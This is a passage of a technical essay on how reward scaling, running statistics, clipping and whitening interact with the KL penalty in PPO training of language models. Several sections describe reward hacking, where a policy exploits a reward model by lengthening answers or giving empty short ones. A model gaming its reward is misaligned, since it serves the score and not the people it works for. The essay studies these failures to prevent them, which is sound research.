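The variance of the scores is the average variance among responses to the same prompt plus the variance of the mean score across prompts. A policy chooses its responses but not its prompts, so it can optimize only the differences within a prompt. Suppose two reward models both have σ = 2, and the within-prompt variance is 4 for the first model but 1 for the second. After division by 2, scores for responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 under the first model and 0.5 under the second. The same KL coefficient β is therefore twice as large relative to these differences under the second model.

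Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, even though their scores were on a common scale. In some experiments they therefore used a controller that adjusted β by at most 2% after each batch, raising it if the KL divergence was above a target and lowering it if it was below. The controller makes the scale of the scores less important, since doubling every score should lead it to settle at about twice the β. It can double β in about 35 batches, a small part of the roughly 1,950 in a run on the writing-style tasks. Normalization still provides a sensible starting value for β and a fixed scale for the critic.

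### What the critic and the optimizer notice

Two runs with the same ratio of scale to β have the same optimal policy, but several calculations during training, including the critic's loss, depend on the scale itself. In the four-token example, the critic predicted 3.0 at the first token and its target was 4.789, so the error was 1.789 and the loss was 1.60. Halving every reward and every prediction halves the error and cuts the loss to 0.40.

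The policy loss, by contrast, halves if the advantages stay in units of reward and doesn't change if the implementation standardizes them afterwards. The critic loss therefore falls by a factor of two or four relative to the policy loss. This matters most when the policy and critic share weights. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that developers often build them as two outputs of one network. Keeping the old balance would mean raising a critic coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 or 0.4. With two separate networks, the coefficient acts more like a learning rate for the critic, and the optimizer cancels much of its effect.

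Value clipping depends on the scale more directly, because its limit is in points of reward. With a limit of 0.2 points per batch, the critic takes at least nine batches to close the gap of 1.789. Halving the scores reduces that minimum to five, and a reward model with ten times the original spread would raise it to about 90. On normalized scores, a limit of 0.2 is always a fifth of a standard deviation of the starting model's scores.

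Normalization also suits the critic in the 2019 code, which initially predicts zero for every input. If the raw scores had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the mean squared error of that prediction would be 1² + 2² = 5. Normalizing the scores on the starting model's responses makes the error about 1 for any reward model.

The Adam optimizer removes most of the reward scale's effect on the size of policy updates. Larger advantages produce larger gradients, but Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient, so a common factor cancels. The cancellation is incomplete because Adam adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator.

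Huang and colleagues found evidence that ε can matter in practice. They compared PyTorch's version of Adam with TensorFlow's, which in effect uses a larger ε early in training when both have the same nominal value. Over the first two epochs, tokens passed the policy's clipping limit 4.4 times as often with the PyTorch version, and the approximate KL divergence was about six times as large. They standardized the advantages, so the comparison did not test reward scale. But if an implementation leaves advantages in reward units and the gradients are small enough for ε to matter, the scale of the scores would affect the size of the policy's steps. A fixed cap on the gradient, such as the 1.0 used for Llama 2, also makes the scale matter when gradients are large enough to exceed it.

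### Whitened scores in Llama 2

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2-Chat, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and combined them before standardizing the result. With R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15, \\ R_h & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

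$$R = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here π₀ is the original policy. The logit reverses the sigmoid that mapped each reward model's output to between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.99 have logits of 2.2 and 4.6, so this step restores differences among good responses that the sigmoid had compressed. Whitening then standardizes the logits. *Llama 2* reports using it to make training more stable and to balance the reward properly with the KL penalty.

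The second reason is the equivalence described above. If the logits have a standard deviation of 2, a β of 0.01 after whitening has the same effect as a β of 0.02 on the unwhitened logits. This holds only because whitening happens before the penalty is subtracted. *Llama 2* presents whitening as important but reports no comparison with a run that omitted it. The formula also doesn't specify which responses are used to compute the mean and standard deviation. If they are computed from each batch of 512, as "whiten" usually implies, they change during training, unlike the gain and bias used in 2019.

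Whitening applies one mean and one standard deviation to the mixture of scores, so it doesn't put the two reward models on a common scale. It also preserves order, so it can't correct a bad comparison between them. Suppose the policy gives two answers to an ordinary prompt. One is safe but so unhelpful that R_h is 0.05, a logit of −2.9. The other has a safety score of 0.14, below the threshold, so its reward comes from the safety model, with a logit of −1.8. The unsafe answer gets the higher reward both before and after whitening. Standardizing each reward model separately, on the same set of responses, would have given the threshold and the helpfulness scores a shared unit, but such cases could still occur.

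### Which responses to measure

The responses used for normalization determine σ, and therefore the effective strength of the KL penalty. Sampling them from the starting model has two advantages. The KL penalty is zero for that model, so the score and the penalty are both measured relative to the same model. The starting model also never changes, so every retrained reward model is normalized on the same distribution of responses, even as a growing share of the labeled data comes from the current policy.

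Developers could estimate the mean and variance from the labeled comparisons they already have, but those scores are likely to vary more than scores on the starting model's samples, because the comparisons often include responses from several models of very different quality. If the standard deviation σ were 3 on the comparisons and 2 on the starting model's samples, using the comparisons would make a KL coefficient β of 0.05 act like 0.15 on the raw scores instead of 0.1.

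A gain measured for one starting model may also be wrong for another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. It also proves that low reward variance within prompts slows training. The minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but the paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with it.

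Multiplying scores by a factor c multiplies their variance by c², so Razin and colleagues normalize reward models before comparing them. But normalization cannot add distinctions that are missing from the scores. If the scores differ mostly between prompts, the standard deviation σ is large, and differences within a prompt stay small after division by σ. If the scores hardly differ anywhere, σ is tiny, and dividing by it enlarges errors in the scores along with real differences in quality.

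Mixed training data raise a similar difficulty. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that scores have distinct distributions in different task domains, and normalizes them within each domain to select prompts, not to compute rewards. Suppose reward scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on mathematics prompts and 2 on conversation prompts, with equal means and equal numbers of prompts. Dividing by the pooled σ, about 1.46, gives normalized standard deviations of 0.34 and 1.37. Relative to the spread of scores, the KL penalty is then four times as heavy in mathematics as in conversation. Dividing each domain's scores by their own standard deviation would remove this difference, but that is an improvement only if the reward model's small score gaps in mathematics deserve as much weight as its large ones in conversation.

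The extreme case is a separate standard deviation for every prompt, as in GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardizes rewards within the group. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) works out the consequence for rewards of 0 or 1. When β is large, the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimal one is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)}{2\beta^2}.$$

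A question that the model answers correctly half the time has a reward variance of 0.25, and one that it answers correctly 5% of the time has a variance of 0.0475. With raw rewards, the optimum moves about five times as far on the first question. Standardizing within each group makes the leading term of this distance 1/(2β²) for both. Using one scale factor for the whole dataset preserves such differences, so the incentive to change the policy is strongest where the reward model's scores differ most.

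### After the policy has moved

The scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 only at the start of training. If the normalized scores for a prompt followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at a KL divergence of K nats would score √(2K) higher than the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when they trained for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, which gives increases of about 3.5 and 4.5 standard deviations. These figures are rough because PPO falls short of the optimum and real scores aren't normally distributed, but successful training should still raise the mean well above 0.

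Fixed constants don't harm the objective when the average score rises during training, because β still sets the same trade-off between score and KL penalty, and the critic learns to predict the higher average. But the −1 given to unfinished responses becomes harsher, since it is 4.5 points below average once the average reaches 3.5.

The mean and variance can instead be updated as the policy changes. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) cites Ziegler and colleagues for normalizing scores to zero mean and unit variance, but it uses a different method, computing both statistics from batches generated by the current policy. Lamparth and colleagues point out that dividing by the current standard deviation gives an effective KL coefficient of β times that standard deviation, which drifts as the policy changes. If the standard deviation of the raw scores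 falls from 2 to 0.5 during training, a nominal β of 0.05 goes from acting like 0.1 to acting like 0.025, so the penalty weakens as the responses become more alike. With a fixed gain, the effective coefficient stays at 0.1.

Changes to the reward model can shift the effective β in the same way. Developers sometimes subtract a term from the score to stop the policy from exploiting a feature such as response length. Lamparth and colleagues show that this usually changes the overall size of the scores. If their root mean square drops from 2 to 1.6, using a β of 0.05 is equivalent to restoring the edited scores to their old size and using a β of 0.0625. A comparison at a fixed β then mixes the effect of the edit with that of a stronger penalty, and the edit can even appear to shift other behaviors, such as expressed confidence, in the opposite direction from its actual effect. Rescaling the edited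 scores to their earlier size removes the difference in penalty strength.

### Tests that vary β

The experiments closest to a test of reward scale vary β while holding the rewards fixed. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a binary reward to train models to avoid false statements. At a β of 0.001, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which contain little that could be wrong. Multiplying the reward by ten and setting β to 0.01 would give the same optimum, so a reward model whose unnormalized scores have a large spread could cause this failure at a β that looks safe.

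*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that two methods with the same optimum can perform differently in practice. One set of runs divided β by 2 in the second stage of training, by 3 in the third and so on, which is equivalent to multiplying the scores by those numbers. Another kept β constant but replaced the reference model with the current policy at each stage. Both methods would produce the same policies if every stage reached its optimum. In the experiments, lowering β worked notably better than a fixed β without resets, but not as well as resetting the reference model. The paper's explanation is that a penalty toward the reset reference model keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage, while a weaker penalty toward the original model does not.

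The closest comparison of ways to compute the standard deviation comes from training models to reason. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) subtracted each group's mean reward, then divided by the standard deviation of either the group or the whole batch. Using the batch's standard deviation was more robust, which the paper attributes to smaller gradients and hence less excessive updates. This supports pooling the standard deviation across prompts rather than computing one for each prompt, but the method tested has no critic, unlike PPO.

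Scale also matters when a bounded function is applied after normalization. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes passing the difference between a response's score and a reference score through a sigmoid. Differences of 5 and 6 become 0.993 and 0.998, so the policy gets almost no extra reward for the second response. If the same reward model's scores were half as large, the values would be 0.924 and 0.953, a gap nearly seven times as wide. Adjusting β cannot make up for this change of scale, because the sigmoid alters the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

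None of these experiments changes the scale of the scores while holding its ratio to β constant. Doubling both the scores and β would not change the optimum, so any difference in the trained model would have to come from the value clipping range, the critic's weight in the loss, a fixed score for unfinished responses, or the optimizer's ε.

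## Running statistics and clipping of scores

Constants measured on the starting model describe the policy less and less well as PPO changes it. Many implementations therefore use running statistics instead. Each update needs only the number n of scores so far, their mean μ and their variance v. A new batch of m scores with mean μ_b and variance v_b changes them to

$$\mu' = \frac{n\mu + m\mu_b}{n+m}, \qquad v' = \frac{nv + mv_b}{n+m} + \frac{nm\,(\mu_b-\mu)^2}{(n+m)^2}.$$

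The new variance is the average of the two old variances plus the spread that comes from the distance between the two means. The result is the same as if the code had stored every score and recomputed the mean and variance.

Suppose four earlier scores had a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The example batch of 1, 2, 4 and 5 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.5. The merged mean is 2.5. The two variances average 1.75, and the gap of 1 between the means adds 0.25, so the merged variance is 2. The standard deviation is about 1.41.

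Some implementations only divide the scores by the running standard deviation, while others subtract the running mean first.

| Raw score | Divided by the running standard deviation | Running mean subtracted, then divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 1.41 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 3.54 | 1.77 |

Dividing scores by their running standard deviation leaves the zero point unchanged, for example at the average score of reference demonstrations. Also subtracting the running mean moves zero to the average score of all the responses the policy has written so far. Both methods scale the gaps between responses by the same factor, so they have the same optimal policy. They differ in what the critic has to predict, how heavily a fixed score penalizes an unfinished response, and which scores are later clipped.

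The order of updating the statistics and normalizing the scores also matters a little. Hugging Face's earlier PPO trainer merged each batch into the statistics before normalizing it. Normalizing the example batch first, using only the four earlier scores, would give −1, 0, 2 and 3. After a few dozen batches, the two orders give nearly the same numbers.

### How the constants drift

With batches of equal size, the k-th batch moves the running mean by 1/k of the gap between the batch's mean and the old running mean. A batch that averages one point above the running mean raises that mean by 0.25 if it is the fourth batch and by 0.001 if it is the thousandth. Xia and Li (2025) point out in *K-Score* that a plain average gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so it lags behind a policy that keeps improving.

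Running statistics can lag far behind the current scores. Suppose the average score rises steadily from 0 to 6 during a run, while the scores within each batch have a standard deviation of 1.5. At the end, the running mean is 3. The running variance is 5.25, with 2.25 from variation within batches and 3 from the rise in the average, so the running standard deviation is 2.29. The last batch then has a normalized mean of 1.31 instead of 0.

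The running standard deviation has grown by half, although the scores of responses written at any one time vary no more than before. Dividing scores by σ acts like multiplying β by σ, so with β set to 0.05, the effective β on raw scores rises from 0.075 to 0.115. The KL penalty gets stronger because the policy improved. Developers may welcome that late in a run, but they didn't choose it, and the size of the effect depends on how fast the scores rose.

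An average that gives recent batches more weight lags less. Xia and Li use a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a drifting quantity from noisy observations. The filter moves its estimate toward each new observation by a fraction that depends on two assumed variances, one for the drift and one for the noise. When both variances are constant, the fraction soon settles and the filter becomes an ordinary exponential moving average. In their tests on CartPole and LunarLander, two small control tasks, training converged faster with the filter than with standard normalization. However, the two methods differ in more than how they track the mean. Xia and Li's formula divides by the uncertainty of the estimated mean, which is usually much smaller than the spread of the returns, so the normalized values are also larger.

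Faster tracking makes the critic harder to train in PPO because its targets change more often. In the table above, a raw score of 5 normalizes to 1.77. If the running mean later rises to 4 and the standard deviation stays the same, the same score normalizes to 0.71. A critic that has learned to predict 1.77 is now 1.06 too high, which discourages the response's last tokens even though its quality hasn't changed. A slower average gives the critic more time to adjust but describes the current policy's scores less accurately.

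A running mean computed as a plain average changes most over the first few batches, which is a reason to hold the policy fixed at the start. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes training only the critic for the first 50 steps, so that it could adapt to different reward models. If the statistics also accumulated during those steps, the next batch could move the running mean by only about 2% of its distance from that batch's mean. The team used a KL coefficient of 0.04, clipped the critic's loss at 0.15 and normalized the reward "based on the running mean", which leaves open whether they also divided by a standard deviation. If they didn't, the right KL coefficient and clipping threshold would depend on the reward model.

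### Clipping at ±δ

Many implementations then cap the normalized score:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right).$$

The clipping threshold δ is the largest absolute value a score can have after clipping. Depending on δ, clipping can have almost no effect or remove most of the information in the scores. The last column below assumes that scores are normally distributed with the running mean and standard deviation.

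| δ | Example batch after clipping | Share of scores beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 76% |
| 1 | −1, −0.35, 1, 1 | 32% |
| 2 | −1.06, −0.35, 1.06, 1.77 | 5% |
| 5 | −1.06, −0.35, 1.06, 1.77 | less than one in a million |

Clipping at δ = 5 guards against rare extreme values. In the example, clipping at δ = 0.3 keeps only the sign of each normalized score. The reward then shows whether a response scored above the running mean, but a score of 5 gets the same reward as a score of 4.

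A tight threshold requires subtracting the mean first. If the code only divides by the standard deviation, the example scores become 0.71, 1.41, 2.83 and 3.54, and clipping at 0.3 turns all four into 0.3. PPO would then learn only from the KL penalty in that batch.

The argument for discarding so much information is that a reward model's highest scores are often its least reliable. When two responses both score above the ceiling, clipping removes the policy's incentive to prefer the higher-scoring one. If there is a KL penalty, clipping also limits how far the policy can move before the penalty outweighs the gain in score. With δ = 0.3, the average score can rise by at most 0.6, from one limit to the other, so at β = 0.05 the gain can offset a KL divergence of at most 0.6/0.05 = 12 nats. With δ = 5, the same calculation gives 200 nats, which barely constrains the policy.

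However, the ceiling on the reward model's own scale is μ + δσ, so it moves with the running statistics. It is 2.92 in the example and rises to 4.42 if the running mean rises to 4. A policy that learns to exploit the reward model raises both the mean and the ceiling, so clipping slows the rise in scores but doesn't stop it.

Clipping affects more scores when the running statistics lag behind a rising average. In the run where the average score rose from 0 to 6, about 94% of the last batch would lie above the ceiling at δ = 0.3, again assuming normally distributed scores. Nearly all responses would get exactly the same reward, and PPO would learn mainly from the few that scored below the ceiling. This slows further optimization by an amount that depends on the history of the run. Even with clipping, a few extreme scores can still inflate the standard deviation and shrink the differences among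 all the others if the code computes the running statistics from unclipped scores, as Hugging Face's did.

### The experiments behind PPO-max

Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance ran the most detailed tests of these operations in language model training. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on a million Chinese instructions. Their PPO prompts were 8,000 harmlessness queries and 20,000 helpfulness queries. The policy generated 128 responses at a time, and PPO trained on them in batches of 32. They initialized the critic with the reward model's weights.

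In plain PPO training, the reward rose and the losses converged, but people and GPT-4 didn't judge the responses to be better. The policy had found patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Its responses grew longer, its KL divergence from the starting model rose, and its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about each next token, fell. Zheng and colleagues call this "pattern collapse". Because the reward could rise without the responses improving, they used length, KL divergence and perplexity to compare settings.

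Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no visible difference. Runs with and without this scaling followed similar paths, collapse included.

Subtracting the mean and clipping tightly (δ = 0.3) made training more stable than plain PPO for a while, but KL divergence and the other warning signs kept rising, which Zheng and colleagues took to mean that collapse would come later. Runs with different thresholds looked alike early on, but in the second half, looser thresholds let the policy change more and reach higher rewards. Higher rewards did not imply better human judgments, so the researchers could not use them to choose δ. They recommend a fairly loose threshold together with some other constraint on the policy.

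The moving ceiling plausibly explains why the effect was temporary. The clipping runs apparently had no KL penalty, so the limit of 12 nats didn't apply. Every response that scored above the running mean earned a reward, however far the policy had to drift to produce it.

Advantage clipping gave similar results. The code standardized the advantages within each minibatch and then capped them. A strict cap kept training stable over the period tested, but the threshold was harder to choose than for rewards. Zheng and colleagues prefer to adjust the rewards instead, because the two methods should have similar effects in theory.

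They also tried combining these operations. Changing the advantages conflicted with clipping the critic's loss. Two combinations converged. One scaled the rewards and clipped the critic's loss, and the other normalized and clipped both rewards and advantages but left the critic's loss unchanged. They advise against mixing many such adjustments.

Only a direct constraint on the policy kept long runs stable. A token-level KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 visibly corrected the policy's drift later in training. Anthropic had earlier used a coefficient of 0.001 and found little effect. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, smaller coefficients led to higher rewards and larger departures from the starting model. A bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied could also stabilize long runs, but changing the bonus's clipping threshold by 10% made training fail.

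The resulting recipe, PPO-max, combines the following steps:

- It normalizes each group of scores with the historical mean and variance, clips them, and then adds the KL penalty.
- It starts the critic from the reward model and trains it alone before PPO begins.
- It clips the critic's loss and the overall size of the gradient.
- It keeps only a small buffer of past responses, so that updates use recent data.
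- It mixes in some of the original pretraining objective to preserve general language skills.

PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. Human annotators compared the English model trained with it to the fine-tuned model. On harmlessness prompts, they preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the fine-tuned model 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred the PPO-max model 44% of the time and the fine-tuned model 30% of the time. The group released its code as *MOSS RLHF* (2023).

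These win rates show that the whole recipe improves on fine-tuning alone, but not how much the running statistics contribute, because the experiments built on PPO-max varied how the models started and not whether the scores were normalized. PPO-max also combines normalized, clipped rewards with a clipped critic loss, which is neither of the two combinations identified as convergent. The separate tests suggest that the long-run stability is due more to the KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues say that they aimed for stability more than final performance, and that stability doesn't guarantee a better model.

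### Why scaling helped in control tasks

The failure of reward scaling contradicted a well-known result. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested all 16 on/off combinations of four details of PPO code that papers barely mentioned: reward scaling, clipping of the critic's loss, the initialization of the networks, and a gradually falling learning rate. For each combination, they trained simulated walking robots with five random seeds and several learning rates, and kept the best learning rate. Only combinations with reward scaling reached the highest rewards within the tested range.

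Their scaling method keeps a discounted running total of rewards,

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t,$$

and divides each reward by the standard deviation of all the totals so far. It doesn't subtract the mean. In control tasks that omission matters, because a robot earns rewards at every step and the episode can end when it falls. If each step earned 2 and the code subtracted 2.5, staying upright would cost 0.5 per step and falling early would become attractive. A language model gets one score per response, so subtracting a mean from it doesn't favor shorter responses.

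The standard code that Engstrom and colleagues studied also clipped rewards, usually at ±5 or ±10. Zheng and colleagues cite that study as support for the view that clipping is useless or harmful in conventional reinforcement learning. But Engstrom and colleagues did not include reward clipping in the 16 combinations they tested, because they lacked the computing power to test every detail.

The results for scaling probably differ because of the critic. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on three simulated robots, but that dividing by a well-chosen constant worked as well as the running scheme. It suggests that scaling helps by bringing the rewards into the range of a newly initialized critic's predictions. Without scaling, the rewards dominate the advantages and the critic contributes almost nothing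 to them.

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a large study of similar tasks, found that normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on two robots, helped slightly on two others and clearly hurt on a fifth. The study suggests that the targets' scale may matter because it changes how fast the critic learns.

Zheng and colleagues copied their critic from the reward model, so it started near the right scale. Scaling the scores therefore had no such mismatch to correct and could even create one. In the four-token example from the first section, the critic predicts 4.4 before the end token and the response scores 5, for a surprise of 0.595. Dividing the score by 1.41 without rescaling the critic changes the surprise to about −0.87, and subtracting the running mean as well changes it to −2.64. PPO would then discourage the end token until the critic adjusted. Training the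 critic alone first, as PPO-max does, avoids this if the critic trains on normalized scores.

### Later tests

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* compared several of these operations under matched conditions. The experiments used Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with about 33,000 training prompts and a KL coefficient of 0.005, a tenth of the value that Zheng and colleagues used. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 judged each model's responses against those of the fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below are corrected for response length.

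| Treatment of the score | Win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no PPO | 50% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardized with running statistics | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from reference scores | 70.8% | 1,207 |

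Neither running standardization nor clipping around the running mean prevented collapse. The paper attributes much of the trouble to large rewards, which make returns vary more, slow the critic's learning, and lead to overly aggressive updates. If scale were the only cause, standardization should have fixed the problem.

The paper proposes bounding the reward, but its test doesn't separate the effect of the bounds from the effect of a stronger KL penalty. Tens of thousands of normally distributed scores span a range of about eight standard deviations, so dividing by the range makes the KL penalty about eight times as heavy, relative to the scores, as standardization does. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds a quarter, so it makes the penalty at least four times as heavy as on raw scores. Another of the paper's experiments shows that the penalty's weight matters, since raising the KL coefficient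 from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward and improved the win rate.

A fixed ceiling on the raw score also reduced reward hacking in that experiment. The clipping that failed had a ceiling that moved with the running mean, so a cap may help more when the policy cannot raise it.

Practical experience elsewhere is mixed. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training framework, lists reward normalization among its measures for stable PPO. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained models of 7 and 29 billion parameters and reported that training "often diverged suddenly" when they normalized scores with a moving average and standard deviation. Standardizing the advantages in each batch worked much better, although the model still deteriorated late in training. They describe the failed runs too briefly to show whether the moving statistics, the critic or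 the KL penalty caused the divergence.

Accumulated statistics have worked better in a setting without a critic. In *DCPO*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. In GRPO, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update, because every reward equals the group's mean. *DCPO* also keeps a mean and standard deviation for each problem over all its earlier responses. It computes two weighted averages of the current and cumulative advantages and uses whichever is closer to zero. On the i-th visit to a problem, a group with identical rewards then gets 1/i of its cumulative advantage instead of zero.

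They justify the method by assuming that all responses to a problem are drawn from the same distribution throughout training. Xia and Li reject this assumption, but it is less risky here because the rewards take only a few fixed values and no critic has to relearn their scale. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, adding only this change to GRPO significantly improved the model's accuracy.

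## Whitening token-level rewards in each minibatch

After any adjustment of the scores, reward whitening rescales the token-level rewards, including the KL penalty, to a standard deviation of 1. OpenAI's 2019 code did this in every minibatch, and Hugging Face's earlier PPO trainer offered it as an option.

### The whitening function

Huang and colleagues reprint the function in their reproduction of the 2019 code. It takes a table of numbers, with a row for each response and a column for each token, and has a setting called `shift_mean`. Its lines do the following:

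1. Compute the mean m and the variance v of all the numbers in the table.
2. Subtract m from every number and multiply the result by 1/√(v + 10⁻⁸). This divides by the standard deviation s, and the tiny constant prevents a division by zero when all the numbers are equal.
3. If `shift_mean` is False, add m back to every number.
4. Return the table.

OpenAI's code calls the function on the rewards with `shift_mean=False`, which gives

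$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m.$$

The code later calls the same function on the advantages with the setting at True, which makes their mean zero. With the setting at False, the function restores the original mean. The setting's name is easy to misread, and one sentence in Huang and colleagues' explanation reverses the two values.

Porting the whitening code from TensorFlow to PyTorch can change the result slightly. TensorFlow's variance function divides the summed squared deviations by the number of values N, while PyTorch's divides by N − 1 by default. Huang and colleagues whiten nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0 both ways. The variance is 0.067 in TensorFlow and 0.075 in PyTorch, and the lowest reward becomes 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch. The difference hardly matters in a real minibatch, because with 512 summaries of 40 tokens each, the two standard deviations differ by about 0.002%.

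### A cost for every extra token

If we ignore the KL penalty, a response of 50 tokens with a score of 4 at the end has rewards with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.56. Whitening turns each of the 49 zeros into (0 − 0.08)/0.56 + 0.08, or about −0.063, and the final 4 into 7.08. The total is still 4 because the function adds the mean back. But every token before the last now has a negative reward, so a longer response with the same score receives less reward.

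The table compares whitening with simpler treatments. The last column assumes a large minibatch, where adding ten tokens to one response barely changes m and s.

| Treatment | Each zero becomes | The final 4 becomes | Total for 50 tokens | Total with ten more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Whitening, mean removed | −0.143 | 7.00 | 0 | −1.43 |
| Whitening, mean added back | −0.063 | 7.08 | 4 | 3.37 |
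| Division by s only | 0 | 7.14 | 7.14 | 7.14 |

The function subtracts the mean before dividing by s but adds it back afterward, so the two operations use different units. This subtracts m/s = 0.143 from each scaled reward and adds back only m = 0.08, which leaves an offset of −0.063 on every token. Dividing by s without subtracting the mean would have kept the zeros at zero.

For a response with L tokens and a total token-level reward of R, whitening changes the total to

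$$\sum_t r'_t = \frac{1}{s}\Big(R - m(1-s)\,L\Big).$$

The factor 1/s scales all terms equally. The term m(1 − s) is the penalty for each extra token, in points of the reward model's score, and equals 0.08 × 0.44 = 0.035 in the example. Each extra token reduces the total reward when the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1. It increases the total reward if the mean is negative instead, or if the mean is positive but the standard deviation is above 1.

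A penalty of 0.035 points per token can reverse the reward model's ranking of two responses. Suppose that, for the same prompt, a 50-token response scores 4 and a 30-token response scores 3.5. The reward model predicts that a labeler would prefer the longer one 62% of the time. After subtracting the penalty, the longer response has 2.24 points and the shorter one has 2.44, so PPO favors the shorter one. Ten extra tokens increase the total reward only if they raise the reward model's score by more than 0.35 points.

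Since whitening leaves the weight of the KL penalty relative to the score unchanged, the optimal policy for fixed m and s would be

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - m(1-s)\,L(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

At β = 0.05, each extra token multiplies a response's weight by e^(−0.70), or about one half, unless the token also raises the score. PPO usually stops far from the optimum, but the rewards still push it toward shorter responses.

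The push acts mainly on the end token. Suppose the critic predicts ten more tokens and no change in the score. If the policy samples the end token now, it avoids an expected penalty of 0.63, so that token's advantage is +0.63 and PPO makes stopping at that point more likely. Standardizing the advantages afterwards doesn't remove the effect, because it shifts and scales them all alike, and stopping still has a higher advantage than continuing.

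### When the cost changes size or sign

The reward that one response would lose by adding a token depends on the length of the responses. The last column of this table shows that loss when every response in the minibatch has the same length and a score of 4.

| Length in tokens | Standard deviation s | Each zero becomes | Cost of an extra token, in score points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.067 | −0.080 (a gain) |
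| 25 | 0.78 | −0.044 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 0.56 | −0.063 | 0.035 |
| 200 | 0.28 | −0.051 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 0.18 | −0.037 | 0.007 |

The penalty for added length changes sign at about 15 tokens, so it would not shrink responses to zero length even if shortening them didn't lower their scores. A longer response loses fewer points for each added token, but more for the same percentage increase in length. Making a 500-token response 10% longer loses 0.33 points, compared with 0.18 for a 50-token response.

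With whitening, the zero point of the scores also affects the reward for length, although shifting every score by the same amount should otherwise cancel out. If the four responses in the example batch have 50 tokens each and raw scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5, an extra token subtracts 0.031 points. Centering the scores on the reference demonstrations gives −1, 0, 2 and 3 and reduces this penalty to 0.015. Subtracting another 2 points gives −3, −2, 0 and 1, and each extra token then adds 0.015 points.

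On a centered scale, the average score often starts below zero and ends above it, so the incentive to write longer or shorter outputs can reverse during training. Suppose the 40-token summaries in a batch have an average total reward of −1 at the start of training and 3 later on, with a standard deviation of 1.9 between summaries. Ignoring the small variation that the KL penalty adds between tokens, whitening adds about 0.017 points for each extra token at the start and subtracts about 0.033 later.

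The scale of the critic's targets also drifts, so a critic copied from the reward model has to keep adjusting to it. In the same example, whitening multiplies differences between rewards by about 3 at the start and by about 1.8 later. If the critic predicts 4 just before the end of the 50-token response above, its target is 7.08. With a clipping limit of 0.2 points per batch, it would need at least 16 batches to reach that target.

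### Fixed lengths, padding and minibatches

In its original setting, the function could not favor short responses. OpenAI's 2019 code kept sampling until every response had the same number of tokens (24 in the writing-style tasks), even after the policy sampled an end token. The total penalty was therefore the same for every response and didn't change which one was best. It began to vary with length only when developers applied the function to responses that end at different points.

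Such responses need padding, the filler tokens that bring every row of the table to the same length, and how the code handles it determines how much of the penalty remains. The version of the function in Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper has no mask to exclude padding. If the padding enters as zeros, it lowers both m and s, and whitening turns it into small negative rewards along with the other zeros. Resetting the padding to zero afterward limits the penalty to the tokens the model generated; without that reset, a short response is also penalized for its padding.

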